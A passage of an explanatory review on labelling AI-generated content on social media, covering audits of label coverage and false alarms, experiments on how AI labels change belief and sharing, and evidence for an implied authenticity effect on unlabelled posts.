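Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 of their 10,722 posts by hand, 125 from each of four platforms, and counted 75 as deepfakes under the EU's definition. Of these, 43 came from searches for words linked to public risks, such as "war", "police" and "storm", and only 14 of the 43 (33%) had an AI label. Deepfakes from searches for words like "aigenerated" had labels more often, perhaps because people who tag a post as AI are also more willing to declare it. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

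The true share of deepfakes that are labelled may be even lower. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes, which are the ones where a label would help viewers most.

### Coverage and false alarms

All of these audits try to measure coverage, the share of items meeting a labelling rule that carry the label. The result depends on the rule. Until December, an Instagram user could post a realistic AI image without declaring it and not break Instagram's rules, though an auditor would count the image as a miss. The result also depends on what counts as carrying a label. Of the AI labels Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram, 60% were directly visible, and the rest appeared only in the post's description. The visible share was 82% on YouTube and 100% on TikTok and X.

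Platforms' own figures don't show what share of AI items get labels. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that people saw "AI info" labels on more than 330 million items on Instagram and more than 360 million on Facebook in 29 days of October 2024. Without the total number of AI items, we can't tell whether Meta labelled most of them or a small fraction.

The false alarm rate is the share of items that should not have a label but carry one anyway. The audits provide little evidence about it because they were designed to count missing labels. Measuring it would require uploading many real photographs and videos, including retouched ones, and counting the labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues found five posts with AI labels but no clear sign of AI, though either the platforms or the researchers could have been mistaken. False alarms have been common with another kind of label. *When Is Content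 "AI-Generated Enough"?* cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning despite containing only benign information.

Even a low false alarm rate can make a large share of labels wrong, because most posts on most platforms are presumably still real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are realistic AI content that requires a label, and the rest are real. If the platform labeled 60% of the AI posts and mistakenly labeled 2% of the real ones, it would label 60 AI posts and 18 real ones, so nearly a quarter of its labels would be wrong. If it labeled only 33% of the AI posts, more than a third of its labels would be wrong.

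Gaps in labelling also leave deepfakes among the unlabelled posts. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected using risk-related words, 29 of the 400 posts were deepfakes without a label. At most 386 posts had no label, so at least 7.5% of the unlabelled posts were deepfakes.

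## How an AI label changes belief in the item that carries it

An AI label may change what people believe about the post that carries it. This change is the direct label effect. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to see the same post with or without the label, then compare their answers. The groups differ only by chance and by the label, so researchers can attribute a gap too large to be chance to the label.

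A label that makes people believe a post less helps them if the post is false and hurts them if it is true. Labels improve discernment, meaning how well people tell true claims from false ones, only if they lower belief in false posts more than in true ones. To measure whether a label helps, researchers therefore need to show people both true and false posts.

### Misleading AI images

Wittenberg and colleagues showed each of their 7,579 American participants one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as AI-generated and misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task meant to distract them from the post and its label, they rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

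In an October 2023 study, 3,223 people each saw one of 14 posts, with either no label or one of four labels. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False". A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 moves the average person from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th.

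In December 2023, the researchers tested process, harm and hybrid labels on 29 posts with another 4,356 people. Some of the process and hybrid labels mentioned AI, and others described the image only as "edited or digitally altered". The hybrid label that mentioned AI lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, more than any other label in either experiment. A drop of that size would move the average person to about the 37th percentile of belief.

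Based on the reported averages, the AI process label alone lowered belief by about 0.23, roughly as much as the harm label, which lowered it by about 0.21. The hybrid label, which combined the two, lowered belief by less than the sum of their effects, although chance could explain the shortfall. One possible reason is that many people already took the AI label as a sign that the image might mislead them, so the explicit warning added less.

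The "AI-generated" label had much less effect on people's intentions. It lowered their stated likelihood of sharing the post by 0.04 standard deviations in October and 0.07 in December, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. In the October experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI all reduced people's intentions to share, like and find out more. People share posts for many reasons, including amusement, so they may doubt an image and still share it.

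Every image in both experiments was AI-made and misleading, so lower belief was always the right response, and a label that made people doubt everything would have looked like a success. The experiments therefore can't show whether the labels helped people tell misleading images from accurate ones. Each participant also saw only one post, and some said they had not noticed the small banner below it. Wittenberg and colleagues expect the effects to be smaller in a real feed.

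### True and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, varied whether the headlines people read were true. They ran two online experiments with 4,976 participants in all. In the first, from August and September 2023, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts without a named news outlet. Eight were true stories from mainstream American outlets, and eight were false ones from fact-checking websites. Each story had two headlines, the original and one written by ChatGPT. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy on a six-point scale, and the other half rated how likely they were to share them.

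Some participants saw no labels. Others saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all the AI-written headlines, on half of them, or on half of the AI-written and half of the human-written ones. The last arrangement imitated a platform that misses some AI-written headlines and wrongly labels some human-written ones.

When all the AI-written headlines carried the label, people rated them 0.21 points less accurate than the same headlines without it. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines. Human-written headlines, including accurate ones, lost about as much when they were mistakenly labeled as AI. Their ratings fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points on accuracy and sharing combined, depending on the comparison group.

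Participants who saw no labels could already tell true headlines from false ones fairly well, rating the true ones 1.32 points more accurate. The AI label lowered ratings of both and left the gap roughly unchanged. Participants without labels also rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so labelling those versions roughly cancelled the advantage their wording had given them.

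Altay and Gilardi also tested a label that marked false headlines as "False". It lowered belief in a headline by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for the AI label, so people didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Altay and Gilardi conclude that platforms should label false AI-written headlines as false.

Labelling an AI-generated image can also make people doubt a true claim that accompanies it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. People rightly saw labelled AI-generated images as less authentic, but they believed the posts less and were less willing to share them, even when the posts' claims were true. If a newspaper illustrated a report of a real flood with a labelled AI image, some readers might doubt that the flood happened.

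### What readers think AI did

Altay and Gilardi ran their second experiment in March 2024, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, to find out why the label lowers belief. Four groups saw the same AI label on the same headlines, but three of them first read an explanation of what the label meant.

| What participants read about the label | Effect of the label on ratings |
|---|---|
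| Nothing | Down 0.10 points |
| A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change |
| A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant change |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Down 0.08 points |

People who saw the bare label assumed full automation, reacting like people who had read that AI did everything. Participants partly confirmed this assumption when the researchers asked them what "AI-generated" means. They agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article, with an average of 5.11 on a seven-point scale, and least that AI had chosen the topic, at 3.29. Readers seem to think AI wrote the article without help, but not necessarily that it decided what to write about.

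However, the explanations differed in more than the amount of AI, since both of the harmless ones also mentioned a journalist. Readers may have cared more about whether a person was involved than about who wrote the sentences, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. Altay and Gilardi acknowledge that they don't know whether choosing the topic, writing the article or both caused the scepticism.

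Whether readers are right to assume that nobody checked an AI-labelled news article depends on the labelling rule. EU law exempts AI text that an editor has properly reviewed, so in Europe the assumption will often be right. If a newsroom voluntarily puts the same label on articles that its journalists wrote and AI only polished, the assumption will be wrong, and the newsroom will lose some trust for no good reason.

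### Science posts in China

For *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang surveyed 433 people in China between March and May 2024 about health and food posts styled like those on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. They had GPT-4 write the posts from articles on an official Chinese website that debunks scientific rumours. Four posts were accurate and based on the corrections, and four were misleading and based on the rumours. Each participant rated all eight for credibility on a five-point scale. For each post, the survey software decided at random whether to add a red notice at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

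In this experiment, the AI label made people worse at telling accurate posts from misleading ones. They rated accurate posts about 0.2 points lower with the label than without it, and they rated misleading posts higher. Lin and Zhang had expected the label to make people check the posts more carefully, and so to believe the false ones less and the true ones more.

People with more negative attitudes towards AI marked down the accurate posts more heavily. On the food posts, they also gave the misleading ones a smaller boost, though still a boost.

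The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable. They also suggest that people see AI as competent but cold, which makes its explanations of real science less convincing. Official enthusiasm for AI in China might strengthen the belief that it is objective. These ideas are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

The notice may instead have made people less sure of their own judgment, leading them to move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had picked true posts that a test group rated above 3.5 out of 5 and false posts that it rated between 1.5 and 2.5. Moving towards the middle would therefore lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false ones, even if nobody thought of AI as objective. The study used only eight posts, all on health and food, so the result may not hold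 for news or pictures.

### Opinions that a label doesn't move

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether a label makes AI-written messages less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and then rated their support again. The study used four policies that few people had firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected its factual errors.

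One group read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, another that a human policy expert had written it, and a third read nothing about its author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points, and the AI label changed that by only 0.11 points compared with no label. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. In the AI group, 94.6% of people accepted that AI had written the message, so overlooking or disbelieving the label doesn't explain these results.

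The result is less absolute than the paper's title. Given the statistical uncertainty, the label could have reduced support by up to about 1.7 points, or roughly a sixth of the message's effect. Older people were less persuaded by a message with the AI label than by one with the human label. The word "expert" may also have offset some of the distrust that a plain "AI-generated" label would cause. Among the people who saw no label, 31% already thought that AI had written the message, so they would have learned nothing new from an AI label.

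Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found in a single experiment that an AI label reduced belief in an article, but they found no effect on opinion. Their sample is the strongest of these studies because they drew 3,861 British adults at random from a list of postal addresses, while most of the others used people who sign up for online surveys. In mid-2024, each participant read an article about universal basic income, a proposal to pay everyone a regular sum, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

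The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale. It also slightly lowered people's interest in learning more about the policy. It did not change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation. The researchers suggest that support for such a policy rests on settled political views, which one article and its label are unlikely to shift.

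Before reading the article, half of the participants had read a short introduction to generative AI and its use in news. The label had less effect on them, although the researchers had expected the introduction to make people more wary of the label. Judging by the reported figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the introduction and only 0.08 with it. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so part of the label's effect may have come from unfamiliarity.

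Labels on political images can also change how people think an image was made without changing whether they believe it. In the two experiments in *It Works When It Works*, AI labels made people think that humans had been less involved in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. The labels did not affect how truthful people thought the images were or whether they intended to engage with them. Similarly, in *From AI labels to trust*, labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly affect trust, perceived risk or willingness to share.

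People may still be influenced by a video after accepting a warning much stronger than an AI label. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which participants watched a fake video of someone admitting to wrongdoing, some after reading a warning that it was a deepfake. The warning reduced the video's influence on judgments of guilt but did not eliminate it, even among participants who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports the same partial reduction in two later experiments with a faked accusation.

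### Why the results differ

The five experiments with the fullest reports, set side by side, show how differently the researchers went about it.

| Experiment | Fieldwork | Item with the AI label | Effect on belief in the item | Effect on sharing or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | October and December 2023, US | Misleading AI images in posts | Down | Almost no change in intended sharing |
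| Altay and Gilardi | August–September 2023, US; March 2024, US and UK | True and false headlines | Down for both | Small drop in intended sharing, not significant |
| Lin and Zhang | March to May 2024, China | True and false science posts | Down for true posts, up for false ones | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Mid-2024, UK | One news-style article | Down | No change in support for the policy |
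| Gallegos and colleagues | July 2024, US | Persuasive policy messages | No change | No change in support or intended sharing |

The size of a label's effect depends a good deal on what researchers ask. Labels reliably change what people think about how an item was made. They often modestly lower belief in what it depicts or claims, and they rarely change opinions about policy or intentions to share. A similar pattern appeared within Wittenberg and colleagues' December experiment, where labels lowered the credibility of the image by 0.34 standard deviations and belief in the claims by only 0.25.

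Willingness to share is also a poor measure of a label's effect in some surveys, because most people say they wouldn't share anything. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the typical answer was already "unlikely", which left little room for a label to lower it.

Whether an item is text or an image matters less to a label's effect on belief than one might expect. Labels would be expected to affect belief in images more, because labelling a photograph-like picture as AI-made removes evidence that an event took place, whereas a true sentence is just as true if a machine wrote it. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, an experiment with Instagram-style posts in Germany, labels lowered belief that the pictured events had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. But labels did not lower the perceived truthfulness of the political images in *It Works When It Works*, and they did lower it somewhat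 for headlines and articles. A label may matter more when the image is the only reason to believe the claim, and less when people have heard about the event elsewhere or already hold a firm view.

A label's effect probably depends on whether the item gives reasons. A headline only makes a claim, so readers have to judge it by what surrounds it, including the label. GPT-4o's policy messages offered evidence and cited experts, which readers could weigh for themselves. Gallegos and colleagues argue in a 2025 preprint of their study that, for this reason, labels may affect factual, logical messages less than personal or emotional ones. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research by Ji and Zhang that partly supports this. An "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset the effect. The Chinese science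 posts fit less well, since they also offered explanations and the label still changed how credible people found them.

Timing can't explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues collected their data within weeks of each other. A loss of accuracy as large as the British one would have been about 4 points on the American study's 100-point scale. That study was designed to detect a 3-point difference in support, so it would probably have detected such a loss. The word "expert", the difference between the texts, and the American participants' greater familiarity with AI seem more likely causes.

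The timing of these five experiments limits what they can show about the present. People answered in 2023 and 2024, when many had little experience of AI. The British introduction to generative AI suggests that familiarity weakens the label's effect, but Altay and Gilardi point out that the effect could also grow if people come to associate AI mainly with misleading content. People have since had two more years of AI videos in their feeds, so the effect may now be weaker or stronger.

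A contrast between labelled and unlabelled items may also increase the effect. Altay and Gilardi cite an earlier headline experiment by Longoni and colleagues, in which the AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only AI labels and by 3.63 points when they saw AI labels on some headlines and human labels on others. Most feeds mix labelled and unlabelled posts, so experiments that show each person one post could understate the effect there. But people scrolling quickly are more likely to miss the label.

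Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies of AI in journalism and found no consistent penalty for telling readers about it. But only ten of the studies dealt with disclosure, and the reviewers could extract an effect on credibility from only five. Two of these found no effect, two found mixed effects and one found a positive effect. This count can't rule out a small drop in credibility, because an experiment with a few hundred participants would often miss one of the size that Wang and colleagues measured. The review's distinction between doubting a story and doubting its publisher is more useful. Readers can accept that a report is accurate and still dislike how a newsroom produced it.

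### Is a process label a mild warning?

People in these experiments may have treated "AI-generated" as a weaker version of "this may be false". The AI label lowered belief by less than a third as much as the "False" label did, which is consistent with this. In Wittenberg and colleagues' December experiment, participants also said that the AI label helped them understand whether the content was true more than the label stating that it "could mislead people" did, even though the AI label gives no information about truth. In October, though, participants had rated the AI label as the least helpful of the four on the same question.

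Other results fit badly with the idea that readers take an AI label as a warning. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the label hardly made people more reluctant to share a post, though a warning should have. In China, it made a false health post more credible. Altay and Gilardi could no longer detect any effect when they explained that AI had only written a first draft, but some of the effect should have remained if readers took "AI" in itself as a warning.

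For news in Britain and the United States, the better account is probably that readers believe a claim less when they suspect that no person stands behind it. That would explain why mentioning a journalist removes the effect, and perhaps why the word "expert" prevents it. The label lowers belief, as a warning does, but the doubt is about how the item was made. A reader who learns more about the process may stop doubting the claim, even if it is false.

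The direct effect on discernment therefore depends on which items carry the label. Suppose AI made 15% of the false headlines people see, which is its share of the fact-checkers' articles in September 2026, and a platform labelled 60% of the AI-made ones and no true headlines. Then 9% of false headlines would carry a label. If each lost 0.21 points, as in Altay and Gilardi's experiment, the average rating of false headlines would fall by about 0.02 points, compared with an existing gap of 1.32 between true and false headlines. Any label on a true AI-written headline would reduce that gain. If the platform labelled a larger share of true headlines than of false ones, its readers would become slightly worse at telling them apart.

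## What people conclude when there is no label

Most posts in a feed have no label, so what people conclude from a missing label could matter more than what they conclude from a visible one. Someone who has just seen "AI-generated" under several pictures may assume that the next, unlabeled picture is a photograph. First Draft, a non-profit that worked on misinformation, asked in *There are lots of ways to label AI content* whether labels would have an "implied un-manipulated effect". Researchers now usually call this the implied authenticity effect, an idea they took from research on fact-checking.

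### Warnings on some false headlines

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested what happens when a platform warns people about some false headlines and misses others. In their first experiment, in the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them true, that looked like Facebook posts. One group saw no warnings. The other saw six of the twelve false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a warning Facebook had recently introduced.

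On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the rating of a false headline by 0.032. Headlines without a warning were rated 0.011 higher than the same headlines in the group that saw no warnings. This increase, the implied truth effect, was about a third the size of the warning's effect. It was about the same for true and false headlines.

The second experiment, in February 2019, had 1,568 participants, all of whom said they were willing to share political content online. For one group, the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across three quarters of the false headlines. They asked everyone which headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. People in the group that saw stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

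Pennycook and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a reader thinks that a headline has a probability p of being true, and that fact-checkers examine a fraction c of all headlines and never make mistakes. A true headline then never gets a warning, and a false one has no warning with probability 1 − c. When the reader sees no warning, the probability that the headline is true becomes p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)), which is higher than p whenever the fact-checkers check anything. If p is 50%, it rises to 67% when they check half of all headlines and to 53% when they check a tenth. Their own model also allows for mistakes by fact-checkers and leads to the same conclusion.

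The model also implies a remedy, which is for fact-checkers to mark true headlines as well as false ones. Both kinds are then equally likely to go unmarked, so a missing mark is not evidence that a headline is true or false. In the second experiment, one group saw "TRUE" stamped on three quarters of the true headlines in addition to the "FALSE" stamps. These people would have shared 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, slightly less than people who saw no stamps. The share who thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. However, people also became less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

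David Rand, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* that the readers' inference is "actually perfectly rational". The design of the second experiment supports this. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and in the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 12 of the false headlines were stamped. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true, so people were right to trust them more than a random headline, though the inference was wrong for the four that were false.

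Pennycook and colleagues warn that if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines, the tags will increase average belief in false headlines and how widely they spread. The threshold comes from comparing how much tags reduce belief and sharing for each tagged headline with how much they increase them for each untagged one. It is about 32% based on the sharing figures and about 26% based on the accuracy ratings from the first experiment.

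Crossing that threshold wouldn't necessarily make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, because ratings of untagged true headlines rise too. In the first experiment, where half of the false headlines had a warning, the gap between the average ratings of true and false headlines was slightly larger with warnings (about 0.334) than without them (0.310).

### What a missing AI label can tell a reader

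A missing AI label supports a different conclusion from a missing fact-check warning. Fact-checkers put warnings on false claims, so a headline without one is somewhat more likely to be true. Platforms put AI labels on items that AI made, so an item without one is somewhat more likely to have been made without AI. A reader who concludes that the item is also true is assuming that content made without AI is usually true. But most of the false content that fact-checkers write about involves no AI.

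Suppose a feed has 100 true posts and 100 false ones, and AI made 15 of the false ones, in line with the European fact-checkers' counts. If the platform labels nine of those 15 and nothing else, 100 true and 91 false posts have no label. The chance that an unlabelled post is false is about 48%, compared with 50% for any post in the feed. In the experiment with "FALSE" stamps, the chance that an unlabelled post was false fell from 50% to 20%. A reader who treats a missing AI label like a missing fact-check warning would therefore have little basis for believing the post.

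The conclusion that an unlabelled item is not AI-made has better support, but how much depends on the share of AI content that gets labelled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are realistic AI content, and the platform labels 60 of them and no real posts. Of the 940 unlabelled posts, 40 are AI content, or about 4%, compared with 10% of the whole feed. If the platform labels only 33, about 7% of the unlabelled posts are AI content. In both cases, a missing label makes it less likely that a post is AI-made but doesn't rule it out.

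### Unlabelled pictures in Germany

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* tested the first of these conclusions with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 posts in random order. Six had real news photographs of real events, and six had images that AI had generated or altered and that the German press agency DPA had fact-checked. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, had a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. For every post, people said whether they thought the event in the picture had really happened.

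Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, or 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rise was about a fifth as large as the 0.27 standard deviation drop in belief in the labelled images, a smaller ratio than in the fact-checking experiments. The rise was statistically significant, but plausible values range from 0.014 to 0.100 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero.

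The researchers also looked at the real photographs and the AI images separately. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, which was significant, and belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not. The difference between the two gains was not significant, and the researchers say the study was too small to settle whether labels increased trust only in real photographs.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same kind of spillover in a much larger sample of 11,044 people. When only some of the AI-generated media had labels, participants rated the unlabelled content as more authentic than people who saw no labels did. The paper describes this as a gain in perceived authenticity, not in belief in the posts' claims.

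### Is the gain a mistake?

Whether the German participants made a mistake depends on whether one judges their answers or their reasoning. Greater belief in an unlabeled image made their answers more accurate if it was a real photograph and less accurate if it was an AI fake. But they couldn't tell the two apart from the missing label, so they made the same inference in both cases.

It was sound to infer that an unlabelled picture was more likely to be real. Half of the 12 images in the experiment were real, but in the groups with labels, six of the nine unlabelled images were, or 67%. Someone who knew only these proportions should have become 17 percentage points more confident that an unlabelled picture was real, whereas participants moved by about two points on a comparable scale. They didn't know the proportions and could also judge the pictures themselves, but it is hard to call such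 a small shift gullibility.

The labels also did more good than harm on the AI images. If belief falls by about 0.09 for each labelled image and rises by 0.011 for each unlabelled one, labels lower the average belief in AI images as long as they cover more than about 11% of them. With the overall gain of 0.019 instead, the threshold is about 17%. Recent audits found coverage well above both thresholds, even for deepfakes about sensitive subjects.

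This calculation is limited because it includes only images that a platform could label. A real photograph with a false caption can never get an accurate AI label, so labels on other posts can make it seem more credible without it ever losing credibility from a label of its own. The German experiment included no such posts, because all its real photographs showed what they appeared to show.

### False claims with real photographs

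*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the EU. It was published in 2026 as *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Each participant saw 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a caption, and said whether they believed the claim in each one. There were six posts for each combination of an AI-generated or human-made image with a true or false claim.

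The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group saw no labels, but the researchers told them that AI images had appeared on the platform before. The labelling group saw "AI-generated" on every AI image, whether the claim was true or false. In the mislabelling group, the researchers mislabelled two of the six posts of each type, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had an AI label. The main analysis compares the control group with the other two groups combined.

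| Type of post | Correct label | Share of correct judgments with labels in use, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | "AI-generated" | Up from 82.1% to 84.9% |
| AI image, true claim | "AI-generated" | Down |
| Human-made image, false claim | None | Down |
| Human-made image, true claim | None | No detectable change |

The improvement means that 28 more people in every thousand would have recognised a false claim with an AI image as false. Supporters of labels hope for this benefit, but it is modest, partly because most people rejected these claims without help.

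The other two changes made people's judgments less accurate. People became more likely to reject a true claim if its picture had an AI label, which fits the experiments on direct effects. They also became more likely to accept a false claim if its picture was human-made. So a cropped or miscaptioned photograph became more convincing because other posts on the platform had AI labels.

The researchers suggest two explanations for this last result. People may have taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was true, much as they do when a fact-check warning is missing. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and made them forget older ways of misleading people. The experiment can't separate the two. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people in the groups with labels were more hesitant to call a claim true if it came with an AI image and less hesitant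 if it came with a human-made one, which would fit either explanation.

### Discernment fell slightly

The researchers summarised each person's discernment as sensitivity (d′), which compares how often someone accepts true claims (the hit rate, H) with how often they accept false ones (the false alarm rate, F). The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A person who accepts true and false claims equally often scores 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. A person who accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones scores about 2.

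The average score was low in both conditions, at 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups that saw labels. The control group accepted 43% of the true claims and 28% of the false ones, perhaps because the instructions asked people to look for false posts. People who saw labels accepted 41% of the true claims and the same share of the false ones. The labels therefore made people slightly worse at telling true from false by making them doubt more true claims.

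This drop is small and only just significant (p = 0.046), and a separate analysis didn't detect an overall change in how accurately people judged true and false claims. The pattern across the four types of post is much stronger evidence. Höltervennhoff and colleagues interpret it as overreliance, meaning that people judge a claim partly by its label even though the label doesn't show whether the claim is true.

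People accepted fewer false claims with AI images but more with human-made ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out, leaving the figure unchanged at 28%. The published rates imply that people correctly rejected about 59% of false claims with human-made images, down from about 62%, though rounding makes these figures rough.

The gain and the loss balanced because there were equal numbers of the two kinds of false post. In the European fact-checkers' articles, the split is closer to 15% with AI and 85% without. If the gain and loss of about three points each carried over unchanged to that mixture, the share of false claims that people correctly reject would fall by about two percentage points. The drop would probably be smaller in practice, since a feed with fewer AI images would also have fewer labels to draw conclusions from. Still, a label could help with every AI fake it covers and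 leave people believing slightly more falsehoods overall.

### When the labels are wrong

In the mislabelling group, a third of the AI images had no label and a third of the human-made ones had a wrong label. People in this group were more likely than those in the labelling group to accept claims that came with AI images, whether the claims were true or false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people took the missing labels as a sign that the claims were true.

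The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. An unlabelled AI image may seem more believable than a labelled one because the missing label reassures people, or just because they saw no warning. Showing reassurance would require comparing the unlabelled AI images with the same images in the control group, as the German study did.

Wrong labels on human-made images made no detectable difference in this survey, whereas wrong labels on human-written headlines did in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment. In that experiment, correct labels worked about as well when the platform missed half of the AI headlines as when it labelled all of them. Participants had no way of learning how many labels were missing, so they couldn't have adjusted for it.

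In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces labeled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not labeled at all, and recorded their brain activity and eye movements. The brain signals did not differ clearly between real and AI-generated faces. But wrongly labeled faces produced a stronger signal than unlabeled ones, of a type that researchers associate with re-evaluating something.

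This is weaker evidence that people notice wrong labels than it might seem, because the researchers kept only the AI faces that had looked artificial to most of an earlier group of 169 people. A "Made by a human" label may conflict with how such a face looks, but not with how a convincing fake looks. Mitrevska and colleagues argue that labels need to be accurate because viewers often can't check them against the image.

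Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked the 897 participants who had seen labels whether missing or wrong labels were worse. About 47% considered them equally bad, 34% thought missing labels were worse, and 17% thought wrong labels were. Most expected that even occasional mistakes would make users lose trust in the labeling system. In focus groups held before the survey, one participant worried that people would "blindly trust" anything without an AI tag, and another said they would lose all trust after a single mistake.

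If people lost trust in labels, they would presumably also stop drawing conclusions from missing ones. That would remove the implied authenticity effect, but also the benefit of the labels. The survey participants had not yet lost that trust, as about 76% of those who had seen labels said they wanted them on real platforms.

### Evidence against the effect

In both of their headline experiments, Altay and Gilardi tested whether labelling some headlines changed how people rated the unlabelled ones, and found no significant effect. In the first, AI labels made no significant difference to ratings of unlabelled headlines, whether AI or a person had written them. "False" labels made no significant difference to ratings of unlabelled true headlines either, so the experiment didn't reproduce the implied truth effect that it was partly modelled on. In the second, ratings of unlabelled headlines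 rose by 0.04 points on a six-point scale, which was not significant.

These results are weaker evidence against the effect than they look, because an experiment can miss an effect this small. In the second experiment, the plausible values range from a loss of 0.04 points to a gain of 0.11. That range includes both the implied truth effect from the first fact-checking experiment, which would be about 0.06 points on the same scale, and the German effect, which would be a little under 0.10.

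The instructions in the second experiment may also have hidden the effect. All participants, including the control group, read that any AI-generated headlines would have an explicit label. The control group then saw no labels, so they had good reason to think that a person had written every headline. The other groups had the same reason to think that a person had written the unlabelled ones. If all the groups drew this conclusion, comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect.

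Text might also differ from pictures for a more substantial reason. Altay and Gilardi think that people assume a person wrote a headline unless they learn otherwise, in which case readers would learn nothing new from a missing label. Someone who already suspects that many realistic images are fake may learn more from a missing label on a picture. If so, the effect of a missing label should grow as people become more suspicious of AI, including in text.

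*It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect with political images. Its explanation is that seeing labelled AI images led people to think later, unlabelled AI images were more likely to be human-made, but also made them more sceptical in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. This is plausible, though splitting an effect into two opposing parts usually requires stronger assumptions than measuring the total.

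Labels could remind people that AI content is common, and earlier research that Altay and Gilardi cite found that people who learn about deepfakes become more likely to doubt real videos. Altay and Gilardi expected AI labels to reduce trust in news and journalists, but neither of their experiments found a measurable difference in trust between people who had seen labels and people who had not.

The experiments suggest that labels on some pictures make unlabelled pictures seem slightly more authentic, at least in some settings. The evidence that they also make false claims more believable comes mainly from one survey. There is no clear evidence of either effect for headlines.

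### Survey feeds and real feeds

In these experiments, the researchers filled the feed with far more AI images and false claims than most people see. In the survey with four types of post, half of the images were AI-generated and half of the claims were false. In the groups that saw labels, half of the posts had one, compared with a quarter in the German study. With so many labels, people can hardly miss that some posts have one and others don't. On a platform where one post in fifty has a label, people may never think about the lack of a label on the rest.

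The surveys took people about ten minutes, but a regular Instagram user may see labels for years. Over that time, the user might come to rely on labels, or might notice so many unlabelled fakes that a missing label stops meaning anything. A single survey session can't show which of these happens.

The surveys also removed most of the other clues that people use. The German researchers blurred the account names and left out likes and comments. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a label, but it probably exaggerates the label's importance, since on a real platform people already have a reason to believe a post from a friend or a familiar newspaper. The surveys asked people to judge the truth of every post, too, which hardly anyone does while scrolling.

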